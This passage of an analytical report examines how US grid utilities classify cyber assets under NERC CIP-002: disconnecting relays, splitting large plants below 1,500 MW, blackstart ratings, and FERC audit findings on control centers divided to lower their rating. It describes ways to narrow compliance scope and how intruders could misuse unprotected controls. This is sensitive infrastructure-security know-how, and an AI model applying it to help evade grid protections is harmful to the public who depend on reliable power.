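NERC's drafting team recommended rejecting the proposal in May 2025, after receiving comments from about 78 companies. In NERC's *Consideration of Comments*, the team wrote that the proposal did not clearly define the risk to the grid, and that CIP-002 has no criteria for singling out particular kinds of device. It also said that a serial line running through a perimeter to a converter is outside the scope of CIP-003 and CIP-005. A utility may list a converter as a BES Cyber Asset if it believes the converter could harm the grid, but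 the wording does not specifically require this. Two utilities with the same converter can therefore classify it differently and both find support in the text.

### What a utility gains and loses by disconnecting

Removing a remote path can improve security, even if the utility does it only to save on compliance. Parker, who criticized the early exemption, wrote in Power Magazine that remote connections increase the number of potential attackers by orders of magnitude and make attacks cheaper and less risky. Suppose the invented utility's engineers have been changing relay settings over the network. The utility removes that path and leaves an RTU that can only collect readings. An engineer who wants to change a setting then has to drive to the substation, but an intruder in the control center can no longer reprogram any of the twenty relays, so this is scope reduction rather than scope gaming.

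If the utility instead replaces the routable link with a serial one that carries the same commands, the gain is much smaller. Outsiders have fewer routes to the relays, but an intruder who takes over the energy management system can still send the relays commands. The relays may have no way to detect a false command, because Modbus and several other common protocols have no encryption or authentication in their standard form. According to INL, the malware that blacked out parts of Kyiv in 2016 opened circuit breakers using protocols of this kind, including IEC 101, which runs over serial lines. A year earlier, attackers who cut power elsewhere in Ukraine loaded altered firmware onto the serial-to-Ethernet gateways in substations, which delayed the return to normal service.

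Disconnecting equipment also makes it harder to defend, because defenders use the same paths to monitor it, install patches and check settings. After its 2018 audits, FERC advised utilities to consider the remote configuration of devices through an IP-to-serial bridge during vulnerability assessments. Verve Industrial, a security software vendor, commented that many utilities avoided some configuration control on their serial devices because they feared that the necessary communication path would create External Routable Connectivity. Verve sells software for this work, so it has an interest in describing the problem as common. The fear is still reasonable, because a utility that opens a path to check twenty relays remotely may lose their exemption and acquire new obligations for all of them.

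The balance depends on what the utility does afterwards. If engineers regularly visit the substation and compare the relays' settings with an approved record, they can make up for much of the lost visibility, although they will notice changes later than they would with remote monitoring. Without these visits, the utility may not notice an altered setting until the relay fails to act during a fault.

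### Firewalls whose failure could stop operations

A related problem is that the standards categorize supporting systems by their role rather than by what happens when they fail. For example, a firewall that guards an electronic perimeter is classed as an electronic access control or monitoring system, which must meet many but not all of the requirements for the systems behind it.

FERC staff found in *2024 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* that this category sometimes understates a firewall's importance. Some utilities had installed "next-generation" firewalls, which inspect the content of traffic as well as its source and destination, and had configured them so that their loss or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. If such a firewall stops working properly, it may "fail closed", blocking all traffic, including the traffic operators need. The staff did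 not say how many cases they found or suggest that any utility had arranged its network this way to avoid requirements.

A firewall can interfere with operations. According to INL, in 2019 an attacker exploited a known flaw in internet-facing firewalls at sPower, an independent power producer, and made them reboot repeatedly for 12 hours. Each reboot interrupted communications with the company's generators. The generators kept running, but sPower had limited ability to monitor them and adjust their output.

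The staff explained that the firewalls in their audits "sit outside of the ESP" (the electronic security perimeter) and so do not meet the definition of a BES Cyber Asset. This seems inconsistent with the definition, which their report quotes in full and which includes the 15-minute effect but does not refer to the perimeter. On a literal reading, a firewall could qualify wherever it sits if its failure would, within 15 minutes, stop operators from controlling the grid.

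The staff did not insist on that reading and instead recommended that utilities consider applying the 15-minute test to supporting systems as well, and adding controls where a failure would have serious effects. Examples of these controls were the requirements to detect and cut off vendors' remote sessions and to rehearse recovery from a failure. The recommendations are voluntary, so a utility can leave such a firewall in its lower category with only the controls that category requires.

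## Splitting a large power plant to stay below 1,500 megawatts

Cutting a relay's outside connection reduces the requirements that apply to it but does not change its impact rating. The owner of a large power plant can lower the ratings of the plant's control systems by rearranging them so that no single system can affect 1,500 MW or more of the plant's output. Engineers call this segmentation, or a unit split, and CIP-002 permits it.

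### What criterion 2.1 counts

Criterion 2.1 applies to plants of 1,500 MW or more. Within those plants, it covers only the shared systems that could, within 15 minutes, harm the reliable operation of units totaling at least 1,500 MW. The plant's other BES Cyber Systems rate low unless they meet a different criterion.

Segmentation is worthwhile only because of the second step. Without that step, every BES Cyber System in a 1,500 MW plant would rate medium, whatever it was wired to.

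The word "shared" left it unclear whether owners should judge systems one at a time or collectively. Three controllers that each run one unit might bring down a whole plant together, although none could alone. The Energy Sector Security Consortium (EnergySec), an industry group, asked NERC to clarify. NERC answered that owners should evaluate each discrete system individually, and that the standard does not require them to group systems for this purpose. NERC added the answer to the standard as an appendix, which is why there is an "a" in CIP-002-5.1a.

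NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-002-7* (2021) explains that the drafters later moved the answer into the criterion. The wording in *CIP-002-8* is "each discrete shared BCS" (BES Cyber System), so the new version will not change this way of reducing scope.

Under the EnergySec interpretation, an owner never has to add up the three controllers' megawatts. If all three run the same software and accept the same password, an intruder who steals it can stop the whole plant, but each controller is still rated low impact.

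Owners decide how to group their devices, but under the interpretation, smaller groups lower the rating only if the devices in each group can affect less of the plant. An operator console that can send commands to every unit is shared, whether the owner lists it as part of a plant-wide system or under unit 1.

Three unit controllers on one open network are harder to classify. Each is designed to run a single unit, but an intruder who took over one might use it to send commands to the other two. NERC's definition of a BES Cyber Asset covers misuse as well as failure, so an auditor has good grounds to treat all three controllers as shared. An owner can avoid this dispute by blocking traffic between the units.

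### A plant with three 600 MW units

Suppose an 1,800 MW gas-fired plant has three 600 MW units. Any two units produce only 1,200 MW, so a system meets the criterion only if it can affect all three. If the builder installed one control system for the whole plant, and operators can start, stop or adjust any unit from any console, then the consoles and the servers behind them rate as medium impact.

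To split the plant, the owner gives each unit its own controllers, consoles and network. Each unit also needs its own engineering workstation, the computer engineers use to load programs into the controllers. A single workstation that could reprogram all three units would still have a medium impact rating, even if the owner had carefully separated everything else.

The units will still share some services. The table shows how a few systems at this invented plant might rate.

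| System | What it could stop within 15 minutes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1's turbine controller, on its own network | 600 MW | Low |
| Cooling-water controls for units 1 and 2 | 1,200 MW | Low |
| Valve controls on the gas main that feeds all three units | 1,800 MW | Medium |
| Compressed-air controls for all three units, with five minutes of stored air | 1,800 MW | Medium |
| Water-treatment controls for all three units, with a day's treated water in tanks | Nothing | None, because the controls fail the 15-minute test |

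Power plants use compressed air to move valves, so a loss of pressure can force units to shut down. A spare compressor would not change the rating in the table, because utilities may not count redundancy. They may count a day's supply of treated water, for the same reason that a coal pile keeps the coal-unloading computer out of scope. But the owner must also consider what an intruder could do with the water-treatment controls, because the stored water would be no protection if the intruder could drain the tanks within minutes.

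The owner can still move the unit controllers down to low impact by putting the gas valve's controls, which remain at medium impact, on a separate network. If the valve controls shared a protected network with unit 1's controller, that controller would also have to meet the medium-impact requirements.

The criterion does not require a complete split. An intruder could use the cooling-water controls to stop 1,200 MW, but they are rated low impact because that is below the 1,500 MW threshold. A plant arranged this way is as exposed as two separate plants of 1,200 MW and 600 MW.

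### Finding the hidden links, and what it costs

A network diagram can show three separate networks at a plant whose units still depend on one another. Many instruments send their readings as a 4-to-20-milliamp current over a dedicated pair of wires, and installers may have run those wires to the nearest controller. If the gas main's pressure gauge and valve are both wired to unit 1's controller, an intruder in that controller can cut off fuel to all three units. The controller then counts as medium impact, even though the diagram shows it on unit 1's own network.

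The controllers' programs can link the units as well. Suppose the program that runs the shared air compressors stops them when it receives a vibration alarm from unit 2. An intruder who can fake that alarm can stop the compressors, and with them every unit in the plant. Engineers therefore have to read the programs and trace the wiring, especially for fuel, vibration monitoring, circuit breakers and the switchyard, where the plant connects to the grid. Where they find a link, they must rewrite the program or run the wires to a controller reserved for shared services.

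Splitting a plant can be harder to budget for than compliance. The CIP standards require many tasks for a medium-impact system, but the owner can list them in advance, and few concern how a turbine works. The owner can't list in advance the work needed to find everything that could stop 1,500 MW of generation, and each link uncovered may require more rewiring. The plant also loses some flexibility, because a program in one unit can no longer freely use signals from the rest of the plant.

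The savings may be modest. If even one shared system stays at medium impact, the owner has fewer devices to cover but still needs most of the same procedures, including staff training, patch checks and audit preparation. A split makes more financial sense at a plant with few shared services, or when the owner is replacing the controls anyway. Older plants with little digital equipment are also easier to split, but they already had few systems to protect.

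Because of these costs, an owner who only wants to avoid paperwork is unlikely to choose a full split. The costs also give an owner a reason to separate the networks, the visible part of the job, and declare the plant split before anyone has traced the wires.

### What an owner has to prove

The consultant Tom Alrich has written that auditors look very closely at claims that a plant of this size has no medium-impact systems. The owner has to show that it looked for shared systems in the right places and that the separation is real.

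Power Magazine describes two methods for the search. An owner can work bottom-up, testing every device in the plant against the definition of a BES Cyber Asset, or top-down, starting from what the plant does for the grid and finding the systems that do it. At least two of NERC's regions recommended using both, because either alone might miss some systems. For example, working bottom-up should turn up a forgotten workstation, while working top-down is more likely to show that all three units depend on one air supply.

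Some of the systems may be outside the plant. Bender, Child and colleagues (2015), in *Standard Application Guide CIP-002-5.1*, pointed out that the requirement refers to systems "at" an asset, while the medium-impact criteria refer to systems "associated with" it. They advised utilities to look beyond the site, for example by reading firewall rules to see which outside computers can connect. At the invented plant, this might reveal that the turbine manufacturer can adjust all three turbines from an office in another state. Such arrangements may be getting more common. *Grid Transformation*, from Texas RE, NERC's regional body in Texas, describes a rise in third-party services for day-to-day operations and warns that it can significantly change how systems are classified.

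Bender and colleagues recommended proving compliance with a documented process and at least one other record for each requirement, and considered signed attestations weaker evidence. For a split plant, useful records would include wiring drawings, copies of the controllers' programs, firewall settings and calculations of how long each unit can run without each shared service. A manager's statement that the units are independent would not be enough, because the auditor needs to check that claim.

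The software vendor Industrial Defender writes in *Lessons Learned from FERC 2024 Audits* that the parts of a segmented plant must share nothing, from control loops to network equipment, and that control centers may not use this kind of split at all. For power plants, this is stricter than the criterion, which allows units to share a system that can affect less than 1,500 MW and keeps those at or above that threshold at medium impact. The advice is still sensible, because an owner whose units share nothing has much less to prove.

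The low rating also depends on the units staying separate, which the low-impact requirements do little to ensure. Once the unit controllers are rated low, the CIP standards do not require the owner to record their approved configuration or authorize changes to it. A technician who connects two units' networks to solve a problem could undo the split without breaking a configuration rule, and the next mandatory review of the ratings might be 15 months away. An owner who wants to be able to defend the split will control changes to it even though no rule requires it.

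Virtualization, which lets one physical machine do the work of several, can also undo a split. If the owner runs all three units' controls on one physical server, an intruder who takes over the server can stop all three. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) quotes the Edison Electric Institute, a utility trade association, as saying that virtualization improves security through isolation and segmentation, which may be true of each individual virtual machine.

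NERC's drafters warned in 2021 that shared infrastructure may pose a greater risk than any one of the systems it hosts. Their draft would have required utilities to identify all shared infrastructure that hosts high- or medium-impact systems, but the final standard omits this requirement. Under the version now in force, the server is itself a programmable device that could affect 1,800 MW, so the owner should rate it medium.

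### Alrich's case that the split is not a loophole

Alrich (2018), in *Are Generating Plants Vulnerable to a Cyber attack?*, disputed the view of some people in the industry that segmentation is a loophole, calling it a popular misconception. His example was also an 1,800 MW plant with three 600 MW units. He argued that if the owner has segmented the plant properly, it differs from three neighboring 600 MW plants only in that its units share a fence, and a cyberattack is no more likely to shut down all three units than all three plants.

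This is a good argument about consistency. The criterion would not cover three separate 600 MW plants, and putting the units on one site doesn't change what an intruder can do through their computers. Anyone who thinks a 600 MW unit needs medium-impact protection should object to the threshold rather than to splitting the plant. Alrich accepted that someone might prefer a threshold of around 500 MW, but he thought 1,500 MW was appropriate.

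A properly segmented plant also passes this report's test for scope gaming, because segmentation reduces how much generation an intruder can affect as well as what the rule covers. The rule measures the megawatts that one system can affect. Because the owner changed the networks, wiring and programs, an intruder who breaks into one unit's controls can now affect 600 MW instead of 1,800 MW. If the owner had only relabeled the consoles, the intruder could still affect all 1,800 MW.

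The split also leaves some related ratings unchanged, because it changes which systems in the plant meet criterion 2.1 but the plant itself remains above 1,500 MW. Alrich noted that the switchyard still rates medium under criterion 2.8. The control center that dispatches the plant must still either count it as a criterion 2.1 plant, which makes a generator operator's control center high impact, or include its full output when adding up megawatts under other criteria.

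These ratings keep the stricter requirements in force at two places where one break-in could disconnect the whole plant from the grid. An intruder in the switchyard, for example, could disconnect all three units by opening the right breakers, however well the owner had separated their controls.

The comparison with three plants is weaker on safety, because the units of one plant usually share an owner, and often a manufacturer, software and maintenance crew, while neighboring plants may differ in all of these. Three separate plants that did share them would be just as exposed to a single flaw, and their systems would also be rated low under the rule. The comparison shows that the rule treats similar cases alike, but both cases may be dangerous.

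Alrich thought the danger came from attacks on several plants at once. He thought losing any one plant would probably not harm the wider grid, because planners prepare for single failures, and that a coordinated attack would be very hard to carry out. He had once thought such an attack impossible, but became less certain after learning of a situation in one part of the United States. He declined to describe it, so readers cannot check it. Alrich also sells advice on complying with the CIP standards, although readers can judge the argument about the fence without relying on his word.

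### Whether the units would fail independently

The benefit of a split depends on how likely an intruder who gets into one unit is to get into the others. Under the EnergySec interpretation, the rating doesn't reflect this likelihood, because owners judge each system individually. An intruder has to break into three sets of controls to stop the whole split plant, whereas one break-in is enough in a control room with spare consoles. But if all three sets have the same flaw, the second and third break-ins may take little extra effort.

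The 2019 attack on sPower's firewalls shows how one flaw can affect many separate locations. Energy Policy Update's *NERC issues cyberattack lessons learned report* (2019) explains that the flaw let an attacker reboot the devices without logging in. According to CIO Dive, the reboots affected a low-impact control center and multiple remote low-impact generation sites, and each device was offline for less than five minutes at a time. Distance between the sites did not protect them because their firewalls had the same flaw. The generators kept running, so the event does not show that an attacker could shut down several plants. FERC (2026) nevertheless approved stronger low-impact requirements to address the risk of a coordinated attack through many low-impact systems.

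A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why the units' independence matters. Suppose that before the split, the plant's medium-impact controls leave a 1 percent chance each year that an attacker will shut down all 1,800 MW. The expected loss is 18 MW. After the split, the owner relaxes its defenses to the low-impact minimum, and the chance of losing each 600 MW unit rises to 2 percent. The expected loss is then 12 MW per unit, or 36 MW in all.

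| Invented example | Before the split | After the split, if the units fail independently | After the split, if one flaw opens all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of losing at least one unit | 1% | 5.9% | 2% |
| Yearly chance of losing all 1,800 MW | 1% | 0.0008% | 2% |
| Expected loss | 18 MW | 36 MW | 36 MW |

If the units fail independently, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 2 percent cubed, or 0.0008 percent. If one flaw gives an attacker access to all three, the chance is 2 percent, twice as high as before the split. The expected loss is 36 MW in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the split nearly eliminates the chance of the largest loss or doubles it.

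That difference matters more to the grid than the average loss does. Operators hold reserves that can usually cover the loss of a 600 MW unit, but 1,800 MW exceeds the reserves from which NERC derived its threshold. If the units are independent, a grid planner might reasonably accept more frequent small losses, and twice the expected loss, in order to almost never lose the whole plant.

Real plants will probably fall between the two extremes. Suppose half of each unit's 2 percent risk comes from flaws that would let an attacker into all three units, and half from causes specific to that unit. The chance of losing the whole plant is then about 1 percent, the same as before the split. With these numbers, the split makes a total loss less likely only if shared flaws account for less than half of the risk to each unit. An auditor could look for such flaws by checking whether the units use the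 same passwords, software versions and remote-access accounts, but criterion 2.1 does not depend on whether they do.

The result also depends on the owner relaxing its defenses. If the owner splits the plant but keeps the old controls, so that each unit's risk stays at 1 percent, the expected loss remains 18 MW. The chance of losing all three units is at most 1 percent, the same as before the split, and one in a million if the units fail independently.

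## Generators and transmission owners whose role decides their rating

CIP-002 rates some equipment by its role in the grid, regardless of size. The owner can't lower such a rating by separating a few networks, but it may be able to give up the role, or argue that the role needs less protection or belongs to another company.

### Generators that can restart a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, because their pumps, fans and controls must run before the stations can generate power. After a total blackout, operators therefore depend on blackstart units, which can start without outside power. A blackstart unit sends power along a planned route, called a cranking path, to a larger station, which then helps start others. Each transmission operator must have a restoration plan that names its blackstart units.

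Plant owners often provide blackstart service under contract. FERC and NERC staff studied nine companies in 2017 and 2018 and found that contracts ran from one to twenty years, and that providers could leave early if they gave enough notice. An owner can therefore stop providing the service and keep the plant running.

Version 4 of CIP-002 made every blackstart unit named in a restoration plan a critical asset. In November 2011 the ISO/RTO Council, an association of regional grid operators, told FERC that this seemed to conflict with NERC's registration rules, which covered a blackstart unit only if it was both named in the plan and "material to" it. Some regional bodies might already have decided that certain units were not material. The Council asked whether version 4 now covered those units, and whether their owners would have to follow all of NERC's other standards. It did not predict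 that owners would withdraw units.

That prediction appears in the technical basis that NERC published with CIP-002-5.1a. Early drafts of version 5 rated blackstart units and cranking paths medium. Some people who discussed the drafts suggested that owners might stop providing blackstart service to avoid higher compliance costs. The drafters asked NERC's Operating and Planning Committees for informal advice, and the committees warned that a costly rating could further reduce "a vulnerable pool" of blackstart units. The drafters then changed the rating to low, and their stated reason was that the likely alternative was fewer blackstart units when the grid needed them.

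### Withdrawals that had already happened

In its technical basis, NERC also says that one reliability coordinator reported a 25 percent drop in blackstart resources because of version 1. NERC did not name the coordinator or give the number of units, so the loss could have been one unit of four or twenty of eighty. The two committees agreed that the pool had shrunk, but attributed this to environmental rules and other risks as well as CIP costs. Joe Weiss's 2009 allegation that utilities had removed blackstart capability is consistent with the decline but adds no numbers.

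Later studies found losses of blackstart units but mostly attributed them to other causes. For the 2018 study, FERC and NERC staff looked for companies whose blackstart supply had changed, so the nine companies were not a random sample. Several had fewer units available than before, which they attributed to the retirement of old, unprofitable plants and to "environmental and other regulations", which could include the CIP standards. All nine still had enough units for their restoration plans, and most knew of others they could call on.

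NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) also links losses of blackstart resources to public policy and economics. Its example is the New York Power Authority's plan to retire small gas plants, some of which can restart the grid in New York City.

These studies don't show that the drafters were wrong. Version 5 rated blackstart units low from the start, so nobody knows how many owners would have left blackstart service under a medium rating. But the drafters made a decision that affected every blackstart unit on little evidence, just one coordinator's figure and the informal opinion of two committees. *Will There be Sufficient Blackstart Resources*, a later paper by the advocacy group Protect Our Power, quotes NERC's explanation and urges FERC to establish the facts about supply.

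### Whether blackstart units should rate low

When an owner withdraws a blackstart unit from the restoration plan, an intruder at the plant can no longer disrupt the plan, but the plan has lost the unit just as if an attacker had disabled it. NERC therefore had a good reason to discourage withdrawals.

The blog post *CIP v3 vs v5 blackstart is low* (2012), written while NERC was still drafting version 5, objected to the low rating for blackstart units because they are all that remains when everything else has failed. At the time, a low rating required no technical protection against intruders. The post proposed adding a few of the stricter controls to the low-impact requirements for these units, including a list of the computers they need to run reliably.

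NERC's drafters considered the low rating a net gain for security because many blackstart units had no obligations under earlier versions. This is true of units that lacked the outside connections needed for those versions to apply. But the low rating meant much less protection for connected units that version 4 would have made critical.

Whether a low or medium rating is better for blackstart units depends partly on how attacks might spread. Suppose a region has 20 of these units and needs any 10 of them to restart the grid, and a medium rating would make five owners withdraw one unit each. Suppose also that during a blackout, an attacker has a 5 percent chance of disabling a unit with low-impact controls and a 1 percent chance of disabling one with medium-impact controls.

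In this invented case, if attacks on different units succeed or fail independently, about 19 units will work under the low rating and 15 under the medium one, and either number is enough. If all the units share one flaw, the chance of losing them all is 5 percent under the low rating and 1 percent under the medium one. The medium rating therefore protects better against the worst attack, even though a quarter of the units have left.

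Spare units also help in emergencies that attackers didn't cause. According to NERC, more than 150 blackstart units totaling 19,000 MW had outages during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. A planner who worries more about frozen equipment than about attackers could reasonably prefer to keep all 20 units.

One generator owner told FERC and NERC staff that owners had little incentive to offer blackstart service from fully depreciated units, because payment covered little beyond operation, maintenance and training. The staff recommended that market operators or other appropriate bodies examine whether the pay was adequate. If electricity customers paid for stricter controls, fewer owners might stop offering the service over the cost, and NERC could base the rating on the harm an intruder could do. Some owners might still stop to avoid the risk of penalties.

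### Power plants that matter for stability

Grid operators limit the power that can flow across certain parts of the network, because a fault while the flow is above the limit could destabilize a wide area. NERC calls the most serious of these limits Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits. To calculate them, operators must assume that certain equipment is working. For example, a group of lines might safely carry 2,000 MW while a nearby power plant's automatic voltage regulator is on, but only 1,700 MW while it is off.

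Criterion 2.6 lets a reliability coordinator or planner make such a plant medium impact, whatever its size.

In December 2014, the grid operator ISO New England emailed many generating companies in its area about criterion 2.6. It said their "Generation Facilities" had voltage regulators, and in some cases stabilizers, that were critical to its limits. Several companies could not tell whether the medium rating applied to the whole plant, one generating unit or only the voltage equipment. A few weeks later, ISO New England gave the narrowest answer in a second email, saying that the Northeast Power Coordinating Council (NPCC), NERC's regional body, expected them to protect the main channel through which each generator reports the status of this equipment.

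Alrich (2015), in *Making it up as they Go along, Part I*, describes a conversation he had with two employees of an affected company and a senior NERC staff member about the first email. The staff member first thought that the whole plant, or at least one unit, was medium impact. This horrified the employees, because it could add $1 million or more to the company's compliance costs. Alrich supported them, and the staff member came to accept the narrower reading.

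Alrich then reread the criterion and decided that the NERC staff member's first answer had been correct. The criterion covers "Generation at a single plant location", and a voltage regulator does not generate anything. In a later post, *Episode 4*, Alrich (2015) explained that the criteria apply first to a plant or other equipment, and then to its associated computer systems, so ISO New England could not pick out one system and leave the rest of the plant at low impact. Alrich still thought protecting only the voltage equipment was sensible, and he hoped NERC would rule that way without pretending that the text supported it.

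For years, owners followed the narrow reading with NPCC's encouragement. *CIP-002-x Attachment 1* (Adamski, 2025) reports that NPCC told owners the whole plant would probably not rate medium if they could isolate the voltage systems from its other functions. Some owners then separated their systems. More recently, NPCC stopped recommending this approach, although the criterion had not changed.

In April 2025, the power company Cogentrix asked NERC to write the narrow reading into criterion 2.6. Under the proposed wording, a coordinator could specify which functions of a plant matter to its limits, and only the systems associated with those functions would rate medium. If the coordinator specified none, the whole plant would still be covered. Gerry Adamski of Cogentrix pointed out that criterion 2.1 already lets the owners of large plants limit the medium rating to certain systems. Adamski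 estimated that extending the medium-impact program to a whole plant would raise the program's annual cost at least fivefold, from several hundred thousand dollars to more than a million.

Adamski also argued that owners had used the narrow reading for eight years without harming reliability. This is weak evidence about security, because the systems may have faced no serious attack in that time. A more useful question is what an intruder could do from the parts of the plant that the narrow reading leaves at low impact.

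In the example above, suppose an intruder makes the voltage regulator appear to be on when it is off. The coordinator might then allow 2,000 MW across lines that can safely carry only 1,700 MW. The narrow reading requires medium-impact protection for the signal that prevents this mistake. An intruder elsewhere in the plant might be able to shut down the generator, but the coordinator would notice quickly, and operators already prepare for the sudden loss of a single unit.

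The narrow reading fails if an intruder can use the plant's main control system to switch off the regulator or falsify its status, because the main control system would then need the same protection. Cogentrix's request partly addresses this by including any other systems that the specified ones depend on. An auditor should also check that the voltage equipment is isolated from the rest of the plant, as NPCC originally advised.

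NERC's Standards Committee had the request on its agenda for July 16, 2025. Cogentrix made the request four months after NERC filed CIP-002-8 with FERC, so that version, which takes effect in 2028, does not include the change.

Two planners may disagree about the same plant. The ISO/RTO Council warned FERC about this in 2011, in comments on a similar criterion for plants that a planner considers necessary to avoid serious trouble. Some planners, including ISO New England, assumed in their studies that some generators would be out of service, so they would be unlikely to find any one plant necessary. A planner who assumed that every generator was available might designate the same plant. The Council also noted that owners had no way to appeal, and that planners would not know whether several plants shared a vulnerability.

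### Transmission owners with the capability but not the authority

Some companies own transmission lines that another company, the transmission operator, is responsible for operating. The owner's staff may be able to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations from their control room, but they do so only on the operator's instructions. Some owners concluded that they had no control center, because the authority to control the grid lay with the operator.

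The definition of a control center now in force gives them some support. It covers facilities whose staff monitor and control the grid to perform the reliability tasks of certain kinds of company, including transmission operators but not transmission owners. Under NERC's technical basis for CIP-002-5.1a, a transmission owner has no control center if it neither performs the operator's tasks nor has an agreement to perform them. Its computer systems can still be rated medium if they operate equipment that meets a medium criterion. Two identical control rooms could therefore be rated differently because their owners had signed different agreements.

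An intruder who takes over the owner's control software can open the breakers even if these agreements require staff to get permission first.

On March 19, 2026, FERC (2026) approved a definition of "control center" based on capability. A transmission owner has a control center if it can control transmission equipment at two or more locations using supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), the software utilities use to monitor and operate remote equipment. NERC had told FERC that people in the industry did not share an understanding of how "control" differs from "authority".

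An owner can no longer fall outside the definition by rewriting an agreement to give another company all the authority. It can still fall outside by removing its ability to send commands, but then an intruder in its control room couldn't send them either. The new definition therefore matches what an attacker could do much more closely than the old one did.

### Counting points for transmission lines

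At the same time, FERC approved a change to criterion 2.12 that will let smaller transmission control centers rate low. Under the version in force, any control center that performs a transmission operator's duties rates at least medium. CIP-002-8 counts more places as control centers, but a transmission owner's or operator's control center will rate medium under this criterion only if its lines add up to more than 6,000 points.

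NERC's August 2024 draft assigns points to lines by voltage. Lines from 200 to 499 kV get the same points as in the substation test, criterion 2.5. Lower-voltage lines, which that test doesn't count, get 250 points from 100 to 199 kV and 100 points below 100 kV. Lines at 500 kV and above get zero points because other criteria already cover equipment at that voltage.

The table applies these points to two invented transmission owners. None of their substations is important enough to trigger a higher rating by itself.

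| Lines the control center can operate | 138 kV lines, 250 points each | 230 kV lines, 700 points each | 345 kV lines, 1,300 points each | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner A | 10 | 3 | 1 | 5,900 | Low |
| Owner A, after adding a 138 kV line | 11 | 3 | 1 | 6,150 | Medium |
| Owner B | 20 | 4 | 0 | 7,800 | Medium |
| Owner B, without 12 lines in a local network | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4,800 | Low |

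Owner B's second rating relies on an exclusion for local systems, which mainly deliver power to nearby customers and send little to the rest of the grid. In the draft, an owner whose total is below 12,000 points may leave out one connected group of lines. The group must have several connections to the grid, operate below 300 kV and export no more than 75 MW, measured hourly over the previous 12 months. Hours when the grid is short of power don't count.

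If a solar farm opened inside Owner B's local network and raised the network's exports to 80 MW for one ordinary hour, Owner B would lose the exclusion. Its total would return to 7,800 points, and its control center would again be rated medium impact, even though the control center had not changed.

The exclusion can also cover a large network. An owner with 47 lines at 138 kV has 11,750 points, nearly twice the threshold. If all the lines belong to one qualifying local group, the owner can exclude them all and rate its control center low. An intruder could cut off every customer who depends on those lines. CIP-002 allows this because it rates only the danger to the wider grid.

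### What the field test can support

NERC based the 6,000-point threshold on a field test it reported in January 2023. According to FERC's summary, the test simulated power flows through the grid under a range of conditions. It covered 22 companies that a change to criterion 2.12 was likely to affect, some above 6,000 points and some below. None had an effect on the grid serious enough to justify a medium rating.

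The test result is good evidence that some smaller control centers do not need a medium rating. It is weaker evidence for setting the threshold at 6,000 points, because the companies above that line also passed. NERC could have chosen a higher threshold based on these results alone, so 6,000 may be cautious for the kinds of failure that the test simulated.

The results could be less reassuring if an attacker took over several small control centers at once. Together, the centers could control enough lines to destabilize the grid, even if each is harmless alone. Simulations that treat each company separately would miss this danger, for the same reason that planning for single failures misled utilities under the first CIP standards.

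FERC approved the CIP-002-8 threshold after receiving no comments or protests, so it heard no argument for a lower one. The consumer group Public Citizen joined the proceeding but filed no objections.

### When to accept a narrower rule

Companies that must follow NERC's standards also vote on the drafts, so regulators should expect them to press for narrower rules. Their interest in saving money does not make their arguments wrong. Narrowing a rule is justified if an attacker could do less harm through the excluded systems than their old rating implied, and if someone other than the companies that benefit can check this.

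The points test partly meets this standard. NERC simulated effects on the grid, but the results do not show why the threshold should be 6,000 points. Cogentrix's proposal could meet the standard plant by plant if coordinators identify which functions matter and auditors confirm that owners have isolated them.

NERC's drafters lowered the rating for blackstart units because owners could withdraw them from the grid restoration plan. They did not argue that an intruder could do less harm there than at equipment with a medium rating. The change rewarded owners for being able to withdraw units that the grid needs. It may still have been the less harmful option, since strict controls on a unit do not help restore the grid if the unit is no longer in the plan.

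A regulator facing the same threat could ask how many owners have withdrawn, when, why, and what payment would have persuaded them to stay. It could also make the lower rating expire on a set date unless new evidence supports it. NERC set no such date for blackstart units, which will keep their low rating under CIP-002-8.

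## Control centers rated too low: federal audit findings from 2024 to 2026

NERC gave blackstart units their low rating deliberately, but FERC's auditors have also found low ratings that they believe the standard does not allow, including at control centers that run power plants. Most of these control center cases depend on Criterion 2.11, which rates such a center medium impact if it controls 1,500 MW or more of generation. In each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, FERC staff described a different way that companies had arrived at a total below 1,500 MW.

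### How FERC staff check a rating

FERC staff lead these audits, and staff from NERC and the regional bodies take part. The audits are not public. FERC leads only a few a year, so most companies on NERC's register have probably never had one.

The auditors start with written requests for data and discuss the answers in webinars, as FERC described in 2024. They then visit the company, in person and by video. They interview specialists and managers, watch employees demonstrate their procedures, and check policies, emails, logs and studies. They also inspect devices the company has rated as high, medium or low impact. These inspections start from the company's own list, so the auditors can find a wrong rating only by comparing the list with something else, such as the generators shown on the operators' screens.

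The published summaries give little information about how common each mistake is, because staff write that "some" entities made it without giving the number audited. The 2024 and 2025 findings on control centers include no mention of penalties, and the summaries mix potential violations with voluntary advice. The summaries represent the views of staff and do not bind the Commission.

However, rating mistakes keep recurring. The 2024 summary's table of past lessons includes at least one on CIP-002 for 2017, 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2023, and each of the three summaries since 2023 has added another. In 2020, for example, staff reminded utilities to apply the points test for substations correctly, and in 2021 to consider the misuse of a device as well as its failure.

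### One control center declared as several

In the 2024 audits, staff found that some utilities had divided a single control center into several, each running less than 1,500 MW. The new "control centers" shared a building and infrastructure, and only electronic access controls separated them.

The invented utility could do this with its 1,600 MW of wind farms. It would give half of its operators accounts that can control 900 MW, and the other half accounts that can control the remaining 700 MW. It would then list two control centers and rate both low, even though the operators would still work in the same room and use the same servers.

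FERC staff confirmed that the owner of a large power plant may do something similar, separating the generating units logically, with network settings and access rules, to bring systems below 1,500 MW. The staff said control centers are different because NERC's glossary defines one as "one or more facilities" that host operators, together with the associated data centers. A single control center can therefore span several buildings, so dividing the network inside one building does not create two control centers.

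Another reason is that criterion 2.11 has no step like the one in criterion 2.1 that leaves out systems too limited to affect 1,500 MW. The control center's total generation sets the rating for every BES Cyber System associated with it. A console that could affect only 200 MW would still rate medium in a control center that runs 1,600 MW.

The 2024 summary obscures this point by citing criterion 2.1 as the source of the threshold. The correct source is criterion 2.11, which governs the control centers of generator operators and which staff cited a year later. Both criteria use 1,500 MW, so the error does not undermine the finding. But a utility that looks up criterion 2.1 will find the wording that lets plant owners segment their systems.

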